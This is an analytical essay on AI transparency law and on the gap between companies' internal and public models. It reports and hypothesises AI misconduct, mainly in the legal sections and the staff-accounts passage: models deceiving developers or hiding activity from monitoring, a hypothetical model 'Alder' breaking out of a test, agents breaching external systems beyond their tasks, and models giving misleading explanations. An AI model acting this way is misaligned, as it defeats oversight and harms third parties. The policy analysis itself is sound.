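Training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The EU's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Providers must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the summary must cover every stage of training and appear both on the provider's website and wherever it distributes the model. A general description is enough for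 some datasets. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect.

For the first year, companies that ignored the duty faced no penalty, and the leading developers appear to have ignored it. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no summaries from leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Of the five summaries they reviewed, mostly from open-source developers, only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. They argue that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. That is persuasive about the effort required, but a company facing copyright lawsuits has more to lose by describing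 its data.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). Later that month, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks about compliance (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

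The leading developers now publish summaries. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 80 across the industry for its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It had graded 64 of them, giving each separate grades from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. It also listed 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none.

| Company | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
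|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |

The threat of fines probably helped, but the only evidence is the timing. Some companies had published by the first week of enforcement, as shown by a Euractiv article of 7 August about "half-hearted data disclosures", which the AI Accountability Lab links to. At least one summary almost certainly came later, since it covers Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card Anthropic published in September.

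Pleias, a developer of open models, and the Swiss AI Initiative filled in the same template and got A+ for usefulness, so the template alone does not explain the low grades. The AI Accountability Lab complains that vague and incomplete summaries make it harder for copyright holders to exercise their rights.

The list of missing summaries is less certain than the grades. The AI Accountability Lab calls it preliminary, and companies publish summaries in no consistent place or format, so the researchers may have missed some. Some summaries may also not be due yet. Palmyra X5, the model for which Writer scored 72 on the Stanford index, is on the list, but it was already Writer's flagship in May 2025. If it was on the EU market by then, Writer has until August 2027 to publish its summary.

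Still, the list gives reason not to use one audit to predict another. IBM and Writer came first and second on the Stanford index, but the researchers found no EU summary for six of the two companies' models, including the newer Granite 4.2 and Palmyra X6. Coverage also varies within companies. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. A map therefore needs a separate entry for each model. A summary's contents deserve at most the grade "reported" until someone outside the company has compared them with the training data.

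## Tracing what the law makes companies report

The law now requires companies to disclose more than training-data summaries. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier developers report on their models' risks and on serious accidents. Filling in the regulator's column of a map means working out which information each law will produce and which it never will.

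Seven questions help trace what a law makes companies report. Whom does the law cover? What triggers a duty? What must the company report, to whom, and how fast? Does anyone publish the report, and does anyone check it? The answers often depend on the definitions near the front of the statute, so it is best to start there.

### How definitions shrink a duty

California's duty to report critical safety incidents seems broad, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises only four kinds:

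- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

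A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Lost share value doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

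A thief could therefore copy the weights of the most capable model in the world, and the developer would not have to report it to California unless someone was hurt. The developer probably wouldn't have to report an AI agent that did $900 million of damage to another company either, provided the agent injured nobody and didn't deceive its developer. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI "breakout" has clearly met the reporting threshold so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. When no law sets a deadline, the company decides when to report. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then it emailed a general public inbox.

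The word "deploy" matters as much, because deploying a model triggers the public transparency report. To deploy a model means to make it available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count, and neither does letting thousands of employees use it.

Exceptions tend to come late in a statute. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents, even if that rule doesn't require companies to send California anything. If the office does this, it could stop receiving reports from any company that chooses to follow the federal rule. New York's law has a similar provision but requires companies to send the state a copy. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Its civil penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must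 report incidents too.

Earlier drafts of a bill show what legislators considered and dropped. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to opposition. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Without the audit requirement, a researcher would not expect to find audit reports in the state's files.

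### Three laws compared

The table applies the seven questions to SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's AI Act. The EU column includes the Code of Practice, which spells out how companies that sign it will meet the Act's duties.

| Question | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | For the duties below, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
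| What triggers a duty? | Release to a third party; a critical safety incident; an assessment of risk from internal use | The same, plus developing or operating a frontier model in the state | Putting a model on the market; a serious incident; a material change in capability |
| What must the company report? | A safety framework; a transparency report for each release; incidents; summaries of internal-use assessments | The same, plus a statement of its owners, offices and contacts | A safety framework; a detailed Model Report; serious incidents |
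| To whom? | The public, for the framework and transparency reports; otherwise the Office of Emergency Services | The public, for the same two; otherwise a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| How fast? | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Summaries: every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California. Summaries: every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Incidents: "without undue delay" |
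| Does anyone publish the incidents? | Only in anonymised, aggregated form, yearly from 2027 | Only in anonymised, aggregated form, yearly from 2028 | Reports go to the AI Office, not the public |
| Who checks? | No routine check; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | No routine check; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The AI Office can investigate; fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

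A California penalty is always less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A company with a real secret to protect might consider that cheap, though a lawsuit by the state would also embarrass it.

The New York column describes the final version of the law, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). So in a map dated December 2026, New York's regulator has received nothing under the law. The new office can write rules that add reporting duties, so the column may grow. But the final version left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

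The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its definition of a serious incident is also broader than California's, because it includes disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta doubt that the definition covers a hack that causes none of these harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

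Illinois passed a third state law in July 2026. It resembles the other two and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Unlike them, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a safety framework start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, so a company that commits to little could pass easily.

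### What regulators miss when a model stays inside

Most of these duties come from a tradition of product regulation, in which a company develops a product, sells it, and is responsible for it afterward. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, ask what happens when a developer uses a model for its own work and never sells it. They read the California, New York and EU rules as of January 2026, along with a bill in the US Congress, and found three gaps.

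One problem is unclear scope. Both state laws require a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A company could reach different answers depending on whether it measures hours of use, the number of systems the model is connected to, or how much staff rely on its output.

The EU rules are also unclear about whether companies must submit a Model Report for models they use only internally. The Act applies to AI systems put into service for a company's "own use", and a recital treats a general-purpose model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act reaches most models used for real work inside a company in the EU. The main exemption is for systems built solely for scientific research, and they argue that speeding up commercial AI development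 shouldn't qualify. Yet they also find that for internal models the regulator mainly receives a high-level framework, because companies must submit a detailed Model Report only for models on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if internal use counts as putting a model on the market, a Model Report should be due as well. Kwon and Casper call these boundaries untested, and a map should mark them as uncertain.

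The laws also rely on one-time assessments of systems that keep changing. Customers want a product to stay stable, but a company can retrain its internal model every day without disrupting them. Suppose the company assesses the model in January and spends February retraining it and giving it new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next summary. The EU's Code handles this better in principle, since new tools or more computing power can trigger a fresh assessment, but the company still decides whether a change is material.

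The hardest gap to close is information asymmetry. A released model produces signals that its developer can't control, such as user complaints and researchers' tests, but an internal model produces almost none. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, because a regulator has to show that the law covers a company or model before it can demand information, and to show this it needs facts it can't yet demand, such as computing power, capabilities and uses.

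Regulators in other industries avoid this circularity by starting oversight earlier. Nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they test a drug on people. New York's law partly does the same for AI. Large developers must file a statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, but the statement identifies only the company, not its models.

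For the best-known developers, the circle is less of an obstacle than Kwon and Casper suggest. A regulator can suspect that OpenAI or Google has passed 10^26 operations without seeing a secret document. The circle is a serious problem when a company trains a large model quietly and sells nothing. Even if a regulator knows that OpenAI or Google is covered, it may not know that a particular model exists, so it can't ask about it.

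### An unreleased model under each law

Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue and offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin trains a research model called Alder in 2027. The company has signed the EU Code and has a safety framework on its website. Initial training takes 8 × 10^25 operations, and the company plans another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards.

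| What happens | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | No report. The law already covers the company, because it intends to pass 10^26 and later training counts towards the total | Company statement must be on file; it doesn't mention Alder | Uncertain. The Act requires notice of models above 10^25, but with the market in mind |
| Staff in San Francisco use Alder to write training code | Summary due if the company assesses the catastrophic risk | Same | Probably none |
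| The Dublin office starts using it | No new duty | No new duty | Duties arise, on Kwon and Casper's reading; a Model Report may be due |
| Engineers retrain it daily and let it direct other AI agents | Nothing until the next summary | Nothing until the next summary | New assessment, if the company judges the change material |
| Alder breaks out of a test and does $3 million of damage to a supplier; nobody is hurt | No report | No report | Report probably due, since the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
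| Alder hides its activity from the company's monitoring software | Report within 15 days, if this shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition | No clear duty unless harm follows |
| The company retires Alder and sells a new model trained on its outputs | Transparency report on the new model, if it passes 10^26; none on Alder | Same | Model Report on the new model, if it has systemic risk; none on Alder |

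In nearly every row, the company makes the first judgement about whether a duty exists. California could end up with one summary and perhaps one incident report about Alder, and the summary would contain the company's conclusions without the data behind them. Even the summary is due only if the company assesses the risk. SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks, so skipping the assessment is a violation if the framework promises one before extensive internal use, but it may not be if the framework is vague.

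The public could go through all of 2027 without learning that Alder existed.

### Telling a regulator and telling the public

SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests, so journalists and researchers cannot use such requests to obtain them. The legislature's stated reason is that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That makes sense while a security hole is still open, but less so a year after it is fixed.

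From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. There are so few frontier developers that even a short description of an incident could identify the company, so the office may publish only totals. The first report may also include few incidents because of how the law defines a critical safety incident, so a low number would be weak evidence that little went wrong.

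The summaries of internal risk are even harder to reach. California's yearly report doesn't have to cover them. California's law lets the office and the Attorney General share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list the summaries among the documents they can share. New York's law lets its office share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies, and its yearly report can include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety.

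SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees who take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who take them to the public. They apply only to employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

When a law requires a summary, a mapmaker should grade the regulator's cell "reported" only if there is some sign that a summary arrived. The records exemption covers the reports themselves, but it is still worth asking the office how many it has received.

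### What is changing

California began building a system of outside checks on AI in 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A California Assembly committee analysis, written before SB 813's final passage, describes a new state commission that would write minimum standards based on existing law and more demanding ones based on best practice. But neither law requires companies to use the auditors, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports.

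On 18 November 2026, California Governor Newsom proposed state safety standards, independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes several recommendations that would give the state more information. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, because an auditor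 who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it.

The figure for computing power may be the most useful of these. Kwon and Casper suggest that numerical thresholds on how much a company runs a model internally would be harder to game than a word like "extensive", though such thresholds might track risk poorly. If a company reported a sharp rise in computing power used for automated research, the state would have a reason to ask what was doing that research, even if the state had never heard of Alder.

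UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the proposals would also have licensed verification organisations give regulators unredacted findings. That could raise many of the regulator's cells from "reported" to "checked". The public would gain less, since most of its blind spots would change from withheld to confidential. The proposals won't bind anyone until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

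At the federal level, Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill that Kwon and Casper examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than any state can demand. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as releasing a model outside the developer's custody, so a company that kept its model in-house would have little to fear from the bill. The bill lapses when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless the current one passes it first.

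The White House has moved faster than Congress, but it has done so without a statute. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The president's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to do this. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

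### The case against wider duties

Companies and their allies object that heavier duties would slow down useful work. Newsom made this argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill, saying it could curtail innovation that serves the public. The objection is especially strong for internal models, because researchers try many that come to nothing and might run fewer experiments if each model needed a filing. Kwon and Casper accept that a line drawn in the wrong place could burden legitimate research.

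The reports could also be stolen. A detailed report on an unreleased model would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services, and a state office may be easier to break into than the company. Kwon and Casper reply that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle secrets of this kind. Their examples show that regulators can protect such data, but Kwon and Casper concede that this takes secure facilities and expert staff, which a state would have to pay for before it asked for the data.

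The three state laws are fairly consistent so far. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard, and a company can deal with their different deadlines by meeting the shortest. Wiley notes that a patchwork of state laws is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. Complaints about a patchwork will have more substance if California widens its definition of an incident and the other states don't.

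Trade groups also criticised the Illinois bill over liability, the standards auditors would use, and its effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so the industry was divided. The concern about standards is reasonable, because an audit means little if nobody agrees on what the auditor should test.

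A more general objection is that governments still know too little to regulate well. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early could lock in rules that don't work, but they defend SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that later rules will need. The objection is therefore stronger against shutdown powers and caps on AI research than against reporting duties, which can supply the missing information if someone in the state office has the time and skill to read the reports.

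## Estimating what unreleased models can do

None of these laws requires a company to publish how capable its unreleased models are. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the release gap, the difference between the best model inside a company and the best one the public can use. They can measure it in months, as the time since the company first had a model as good as the best one it now sells, or in capability, as how much better its best internal model is today.

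The gap in months and the gap in capability can change separately. If a company stops releasing models in January but keeps training new ones, by June the first gap will have grown by five months and the second by however much the new models improved. If it also stops improving its models, only the gap in months grows. Anthropic may soon provide a real example. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. He also delayed pretraining the next model, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January.

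### Dating a model after its release

The simplest way to measure the gap in months is to wait for a release, then find out when the company finished training the model. Buck and Anders give two examples in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It also kept o1 secret for about ten months. o1 was its first reasoning model, a type of model that learns to work through a problem in writing before answering.

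The length of the gap before public release depends on which events one counts. The ten months for o1 run from November 2023, when a forerunner called Q* already existed, to September 2024, when OpenAI first released a version. But OpenAI's chief scientist dates the first convincing results from this research to mid-2023 (Pachocki 2026, *An Alien Mind*), which makes the gap more than a year. Counting from then to the full release in December 2024 gives about a year and a half. A map should use the same start and end points for every model. The first day the company uses a model for real work is a good start point, because the model can affect the outside world from then on.

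According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and the public still couldn't use it four months later. But Anthropic published test results about a month after internal deployment, as Buck and Anders point out, so outsiders knew roughly what the model could do long before they could try it.

This method gives an answer only after the gap has closed, and it leaves out models that never reach the public. OpenAI gave up on releasing the successor to its Astra model in September after it did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). An average that covers only released models will therefore be too low. It is better to also list models that have not been released, with entries such as "at least three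 months so far".

The best recent dates come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. It had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three recent unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, the oldest had finished training at least three months earlier and the newest at most about two months earlier. METR used codenames, so outsiders can't tell whether any model Anthropic releases later is one of the three. METR also found a 2022 model that Anthropic never released.

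### Results from models nobody else can use

A company can also announce something that an unreleased model has done. The most impressive case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter *AI #196*, credits to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the evidence that the theorem is true is graded "repeatable". The evidence for how Claude and Alpöge divided the work is graded only "stated".

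The proof shows the minimum that Anthropic's best model can do, but it doesn't measure the release gap. To measure that, someone would have to give the best released model the same problem, with the same human help and computing budget. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. That figure is offhand, but even a ratio of 100 would make it hard to tell whether a result came from a better model or a bigger computing budget.

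The comparison also gets harder with time because future models may learn the published proof from their training data, so reproducing it won't show that they could have found it. Unpublished problems make better tests. Daily Sabah reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. That is stronger evidence than a single proof, but outsiders would also need to know how many problems the model tried.

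### Company statements

Pachocki's November essay is unusual because it quantifies progress inside a company. Its log-perplexity scores are easier to picture as probabilities. If Pachocki uses natural logarithms, as is standard, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that it gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric mean). GPT-4's 0.91 corresponds to about 40%. Pachocki writes that OpenAI began producing groundbreaking mathematics when it switched to a model that scored about 0.76, or 47%. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

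GPT-4 and a model that does research mathematics score seven percentage points apart, and no one could have predicted the difference in their abilities from the scores alone.

OpenAI's chart of these scores also offers a rare view of the release gap. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads it as showing a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. But the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from training after pretraining, and Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reasoning. Two models with nearly equal scores could therefore differ greatly in ability. Pachocki also warns that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and that smaller improvements will mean larger leaps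 in ability as models approach it.

Microsoft has since published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are directly comparable because the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft scored only its own model, though, so OpenAI's figures are still just "stated".

Most company statements are much vaguer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. This was a useful early warning because the threshold has a published definition, but outsiders still couldn't tell from it how far past the threshold Astra might be.

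Companies sometimes also state what their models can't do. Amodei writes that AI can't yet build its own successor without human involvement. An AI company has an obvious reason to reassure people on this point, but METR's findings lend the claim some support. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can use a single published result to establish the minimum a model can do, but they can't test a claim about its limits without access to the model.

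### Staff accounts

Axios's report of 24 November 2026 is still the fullest account from people who know the unreleased models. According to Business Today, its more than two dozen unnamed sources called these models far more capable than the public ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts that keeping the models under control was difficult or even impossible in some tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations. However, *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports that the internal models have not yet reached the point of far surpassing human intelligence in almost every field.

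In their reported replies, neither company disputed that the models exist. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

"Far more capable" could describe a model two months ahead or one ten months ahead. Two dozen people may be repeating what a few colleagues told them, and AI companies restrict what staff can learn about other teams' work. Staff can even misjudge a model they use every day. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

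Here is how the evidence grades for the public in early December 2026:

| Evidence | What it shows about the gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training date | About seven months, in 2022–23 | Stated |
| History of o1 | Ten months or more, ending in 2024 | Stated |
| METR's dates for Anthropic's models | At least three months for one model, as of 5 November | Checked |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A floor on capability; no comparison with released models | Repeatable for the proof, stated for Claude's part in it |
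| OpenAI's log-perplexity scores | The next internal model predicts text better than GPT-6.2 | Stated |
| Axios's sources | Better models exist at two companies; size of the gap unknown | Stated |

### Turning months into capability

When AI improves faster, the same gap in months between internal and public models means a larger difference in capability. METR measures progress by the length of software tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human programmer would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, an internal model *g* months ahead of the public one can complete tasks 2^(*g*/*d*) times as long. For a three-month gap and a four-month doubling time, the factor is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7.

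| Doubling time | Three-month gap | Six-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

METR used to estimate that the length of tasks AI models can finish doubles every seven months. Its updated measurements from early 2026 imply that it grows about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. This is the best measured figure to use, but it is uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-5 could finish three-hour tasks in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 could finish 12-hour tasks the following February, which is two doublings in six months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The doubling time between those two models would be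 about eight months at the low end of that interval and about six weeks at the high end.

Progress appears to have sped up since then. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The research group Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. Between o1 and GPT-5, task length doubled about every 3.7 months. If that pace also increased by a factor of 1.9, task length would now double about every two months. This extrapolates across two companies and two kinds of measurement, so two months works best as the fast case in an estimate.

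Unreleased models affect the estimate of the trend too. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9, partly because it could include newer models that the public hadn't seen. The difference is well within METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), but anyone who sees only released models will tend to notice an acceleration late.

AI may be improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Benchmark tasks have clear goals and easily checked answers, which much real work lacks. The multipliers in the table are therefore a reasonable guide for well-defined tasks like finding a software flaw, but probably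 too high for running a project.

They also assume that capabilities grow smoothly. If Pachocki is right that mathematical ability arrived suddenly, a gap of a few weeks could separate a public model that can't do something dangerous from an internal one that can.

### Will the gap widen?

Buck and Anders think outsiders currently miss little. They estimate that working inside a frontier company would be worth about as much to Buck, a well-connected researcher, as seeing 2.5 months ahead. This is a guess, though it is close to the median view of the company staff Buck asked. Someone without Buck's contacts would be further behind. The estimate is low mainly because they think companies hold little private information that matters for safety. They consider early knowledge of what models can do a secondary advantage of working inside, and think competition has shrunk it by pushing companies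 to release models soon after testing them. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 for seven months because nobody else had anything like it, but a company that waited that long now could lose its customers to a rival. Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November is consistent with this pressure to release quickly.

Patel argues that companies' incentives to release models are about to reverse. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help a company build the next one, such as setting up safeguards, arranging secure access through cloud partners, dealing with lawyers, and training the model to make slides and animated videos. As AI speeds up AI research, a company will lose more progress for each week it spends on a launch. Each release may also provoke a stronger public reaction if it threatens more jobs. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first will also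 care less about revenue from today's models. Even if public models stay the same number of months behind internal ones, Patel notes, faster progress will widen the gap in capability.

AI Futures Notes raises the concern that legal duties triggered by release, such as California's transparency reports, give companies a reason to delay releases while leaving internal use mostly unregulated. The effect is probably small for a company with billions in revenue, but any delay keeps models out of public view for longer.

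Buck and Anders, like Patel, expect companies to become more secretive if one of them pulls clearly ahead, because the leader would no longer need to release models to keep up. They disagree mostly about whether that has started. Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's abandoned release suggest that gaps are getting longer, as Patel predicts. But both decisions reportedly came from safety concerns, so they are weaker evidence for his account of the incentives.

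### Proposals to limit the gap

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models during a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. This would give people time to study each model before it was used to build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work.

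Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait. Modelling by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days by about two weeks. The estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Still, two months is a modest delay for anyone worried about China, since Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most.

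The public wouldn't learn anything from a waiting period alone, because a company could keep the model secret throughout. Patel therefore proposes an amendment that would let a company use a model to build its successor only after that model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. The amendment would directly limit the most worrying part of the gap, because outsiders would already be familiar with any model helping to build the next one. It wouldn't stop a company from keeping a stronger model for other work, such as mathematics.

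The main objection is that a determined user might keep rewording a request until a released model helped with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company whose monitoring can't catch such a user shouldn't let the same model build its successor, which is a more dangerous job. That is persuasive about monitoring, but Patel overlooks a difference between users. A model that faithfully does what people ask could be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers but dangerous with a billion strangers. Under the amendment, the company would have to leave such a model out of its research until it had safeguards good enough for the public.

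AI Futures Notes, which also favours a small gap, accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It expects the balance to shift towards early release over several years, because early release lets more people find a model's dangers and build defences. It considers a potentially larger drawback of release to be that rivals can use the model for their own AI research or train on its outputs. Patel's provision for refusals would help limit misuse but do little to stop rivals from using the model in these ways.

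Companies are also considering a middle course of offering advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would reduce misuse, but outsiders would learn less about the models because they could test only the applications, which would hide the models' full abilities.

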